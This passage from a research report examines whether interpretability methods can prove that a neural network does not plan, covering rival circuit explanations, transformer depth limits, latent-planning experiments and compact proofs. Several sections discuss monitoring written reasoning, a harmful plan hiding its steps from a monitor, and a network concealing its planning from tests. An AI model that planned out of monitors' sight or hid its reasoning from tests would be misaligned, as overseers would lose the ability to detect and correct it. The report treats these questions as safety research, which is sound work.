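| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always matches the second input. Both circuits therefore reproduce the network perfectly, and neither has an unnecessary component. If the first input represented a future move, the network would use that move according to only one of the two explanations.

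Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rival explanations in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways.

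They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as an algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

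These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for planning. A task with so few distinct inputs rules out few explanations, and the number of rivals fell when networks learned several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. The rival explanations of a larger network might also all imply the same answer about whether it plans. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that real models have fewer rival circuits for confident answers than for uncertain ones. This makes planning harder to study, because it should matter most in difficult decisions, where models are probably less confident.

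Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the candidates to one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remain after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. In one example from the paper, a symmetry of the model swaps two equally small explanations, so any criterion that respects that symmetry ranks them equally.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under minimal assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if researchers may use any translation, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. By that standard, no network could lack planning. To show that planning is absent, researchers therefore have to restrict the translations, for example to weighted sums. But the stricter the restriction, the more likely they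 are to miss plans that a network stores in a complicated code, and the theorem doesn't establish how strict the restriction should be.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network must have one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This makes the problem more manageable, because a claim of absence then requires only that no acceptable explanation includes planning, not that there is a unique explanation. Somebody could check all 45,000 or so explanations of the tiny network studied by Méloux and colleagues, but nobody can even list those of a language model. The practical alternative is to find inputs or interventions for which the planning and non-planning explanations predict different behaviour, such as swapping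 the 9 and the 0 in the cart's maze.

### Too few layers to plan

A network's design can also rule out some kinds of planning. Each layer of a transformer depends on the one before it, so a network with 15 layers has only 15 rounds of computation in a forward pass. If a plan requires more rounds than that, the network can't form it in one pass. This argument doesn't rely on a probe, which could overlook a plan.

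Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, such as ones that check whether at least half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the problem, but not exponentially. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers within TC⁰ when they don't write out their reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, under standard but unproved assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore can't directly determine whether two points in a graph are connected. A planner with this limitation could not always tell whether its goal was reachable.

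This result applies only to a single network that must handle graphs of every size. For graphs up to a certain size, a moderate number of layers is enough, because a network can repeatedly double the distance it covers. If every point has a list of the points within four steps, combining the lists of those points gives every point within eight. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs with 2.1 billion. These figures imply two more layers each time the number of points doubles, plus 18 regardless of size.

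*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a more economical construction. With k layers, a transformer can check which points lie within

look-ahead = 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

Six layers are enough to look ahead 9 steps, and 15 layers are enough for 4,097. The six-layer tree transformer in the earlier example climbed only one edge per layer, so its limit came partly from the method it had learned. Assuming one step per layer would therefore badly underestimate how far a network could look ahead.

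The construction needs larger activation vectors for larger graphs, and it checks only whether a point is reachable, not which route is shortest. It also needs the whole graph in the input, whereas a chess network receives one position and has to work out the rest. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, far too many to represent separately on 64 squares. The network would have to search selectively, and a bound on exhaustive search doesn't rule that out.

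Doubling may be impossible for some tasks. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if its steps depend on one another in a way that prevents efficient parallel computation. Their examples include physical simulation and sequential decision-making. For such problems, the number of layers limits exact solutions much more severely. A network could still approximate the answer, and 15 layers should easily be enough to look two or three moves ahead.

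### What networks learn to do in one pass

Networks often learn less than their design allows. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far language models can plan in a single forward pass. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model is given a target at the end of one branch and has to name the first point on the way there from the centre. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connection through several points to do better than guessing.

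A small transformer trained from scratch managed up to three steps of latent planning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in the prompt. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the steps solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

The experiments don't show that seven steps is an upper limit for GPT-5.4. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems solved some problems with up to eight. Failing to learn a task directly was therefore poor evidence that a network couldn't do it. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. They state that their results don't rule out deeper latent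 planning, and newer models may go further.

Written reasoning loosens the theoretical limit as well. Attention lets a language model read activations from earlier positions, but each layer can read only what the layers below it have produced. A chain of computation that runs only through stored activations therefore can't be longer than the number of layers. Written tokens let the network extend the chain, because each one enters the next forward pass at the first layer. The network can write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

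According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any computer program. Recurrence also allows more sequential computation. The DRC, the Sokoban agent, performs nine successive layers of computation per move and keeps its memory between moves, so after 50 moves a plan could have passed through 450 layers. Limited depth is therefore a useful argument against long, exact plans within one pass of a transformer, but it is of little use against short plans or an agent that carries its plan from one move to the next.

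### Proving a theorem about the weights

A proof can cover every input to a network, including those left out when testing on examples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers with one layer and one attention head. The network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It does this by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copying the number it attends to.

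There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on every one gives its exact accuracy, but that method soon becomes impractical. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to write shorter proofs, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. They tested the proofs on 151 trained networks:

| Proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
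| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without a refinement for adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs scale much better. If the network received ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many inputs to run, while the second proof in the table would need only about six times as much computation. But its guarantee is already weaker, and the shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy far below the network's real accuracy.

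The parts of the network that the explanation treats as noise weaken the guarantee. A proof has to assume that they cause as much error as possible, and these worst cases accumulate. If each of 20 layers could at worst double the error from the layer before, the proof would have to allow for errors growing about a millionfold, even if they usually cancel out. In one case, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and got an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

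A more basic problem is that these proofs establish only how accurate a network is, and a planner could be just as accurate as a heuristic. A theorem showing that planning is absent would have to be about the mechanism the network uses.

Hadad and colleagues come closer to this. They prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network throughout a region of inputs, such as all small changes to a given image. Circuits chosen by testing samples kept this agreement in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits kept it in every case and were only slightly larger. However, the networks were small image classifiers, and finding a proven circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

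Researchers could apply the same method to a circuit that has no access to future steps. If they proved that the circuit always chooses the same action as the full network in some region, planning would make no difference to the network's actions there. The result would be strong even if other explanations also fit, because this report doesn't count a plan that never changes an action as internal planning. Nobody seems to have proved this for a network suspected of planning.

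Proofs cannot yet cover a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff can prove limits on how far a stand-in departs from GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. Retraining a stand-in for one layer reduced the proven limit by about 90%. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one block lies within the region they have checked for the next block. These regions are currently too small, by a factor of about five in one layer. Ladner and Althoff also warn that even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for something the model represents.

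Researchers have written compact proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as another bottleneck. It proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a stand-in whose features can span several layers. AI may also help. Ladner and Althoff used it to formalize their own proofs for a proof checker. But writing proofs faster won't tighten a loose guarantee. That requires understanding why the unexplained parts don't add up to a large error, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

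### Making a narrower claim

"This network doesn't plan" covers every kind of planning, every input and every distance into the future. A narrower claim is much easier to test, such as the claim that in chess puzzles with a single obvious reply, no representation of the player's fourth move in a line changes this network's choice of the first move. It specifies a mechanism, a set of inputs and a horizon, so other researchers know what would refute it. The existing evidence doesn't quite support this narrower claim for the Leela network that Cruz tested, because the effect of the fourth move was small but not zero.

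A narrow claim can still be useful if it matches the decision someone has to make. Suppose a harmful task requires 20 dependent steps, and a language model can plan at most seven within one pass. The model would have to write down some of its intermediate results, where a monitor might notice them. Xu and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument for monitoring written reasoning.

The argument has two weaknesses. The experiments don't establish that seven steps is the maximum, as the results from training on shorter problems show. A limit on the number of steps also wouldn't limit a plan's consequences. The steps in a star graph are all tiny, but in a larger task a single step could be "get access to the server", which the network might carry out with routines it has already learned. A plan with three such steps could do more damage than a path through 20 points.

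*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests making AI systems safer by ensuring that they can plan only over a short horizon. Its main proposal is a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It also considers ways to keep this system from becoming an agent, such as avoiding persistent recurrence, which would remove one way of carrying a plan from one forward pass to the next. Design choices like these would make a claim of absence easier to support, but somebody would still have to check the trained network, because a network can learn to plan without being designed to, as the DRC did.

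### Problems that remain for every approach

The definition matters more for a claim of absence than for a discovery. It is easier to show that a network doesn't meet a more demanding definition, but the result is less reassuring. Search, for example, has more requirements than look-ahead. Showing that the invented cart network never represents a future on the left would be enough to rule out search. Ruling out look-ahead would require excluding every representation of a future step that affects the present one, which is impossible here because the network does look ahead.

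A system can also optimize over many passes when no single pass contains a plan. Suppose a robot in a maze always enters the first unexplored corridor and turns back at dead ends. Each decision follows a simple rule, but together they amount to a depth-first search, with the robot's record of explored corridors as its memory. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes a transformer that searches this way, choosing one move at a time, with or without looking several steps ahead. A language model that tries a solution, reads the error message and tries another does something similar. None of this is internal planning if the options are compared outside the activations, but predicting whether the system will reach its goal still requires taking it into account.

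A network might also plan on inputs that nobody tested. Suppose researchers examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs with a perfect test and find no planning. They can be 95% confident that the network plans on fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs. If it runs a million times a day, it could still plan nearly 1,000 times a day. The calculation applies only to inputs of the same kind. A network might plan only in unfamiliar situations, where its heuristics no longer give a clear answer. If a network had learned to conceal its planning from tests, all of this evidence would be less reliable.

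### Can interpretability provide assurance?

A planner could in principle behave exactly like a heuristic, so any demonstration that planning is absent will have to involve the network's internals. This gives researchers who hope for assurance from interpretability a good argument for studying those internals.

Hadad and colleagues expect their guarantees to extend to larger networks as verification tools improve. Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain parts of a model to make it easier to verify, and design future models with verification in mind. Changing models in these ways seems more promising than trying to prove things about a network that wasn't designed to be understood.

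Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the Othello probes, argues in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current interpretability methods are unlikely to become reliable enough to rule out deception in very capable systems. Nanda thinks behavioural methods also have serious limits, and still supports interpretability research as one of several imperfect safeguards. The same objection applies to planning, because a method that misses part of a network's computation can't show that planning is absent.

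In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They treat trying to understand a model completely and using interpretability for particular safety tasks as separate lines of research with different aims. They list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

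The sceptics have the better case that planning cannot be shown to be absent from today's large language models. The proofs cover only single layers or much smaller networks, and the explanations leave too much out. But the proofs do show what assurance would look like, and a developer who wanted it could choose a smaller or more restricted network for a critical task. Interpretability can also change a decision without providing certainty, since a developer has reason to act if a search finds a plan and reason to worry less if a well-tested search finds nothing.

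### Goals without planning

Even a perfect proof that a network doesn't plan might not settle whether it pursues a goal. A network could pursue a goal through thousands of heuristics, each of which pushes it in the right direction in a particular kind of situation. Similarly, a chess player can play to win without ever calculating a line.

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective. Brown and Young trained agents that had fairly consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, and measuring those preferences did not require showing that the agents planned.

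A network that can't plan should get stuck more often when an obstacle is unlike anything in its training, because it can't work out new routes to its goal. This limitation is less of a safeguard if the network was trained on an enormous range of situations, since few obstacles will be entirely new to it. Anyone worried about what a network is pursuing should therefore test that directly, using a method that works whether or not the network plans. The method is to separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, as researchers did when they moved the cheese away from the corner.
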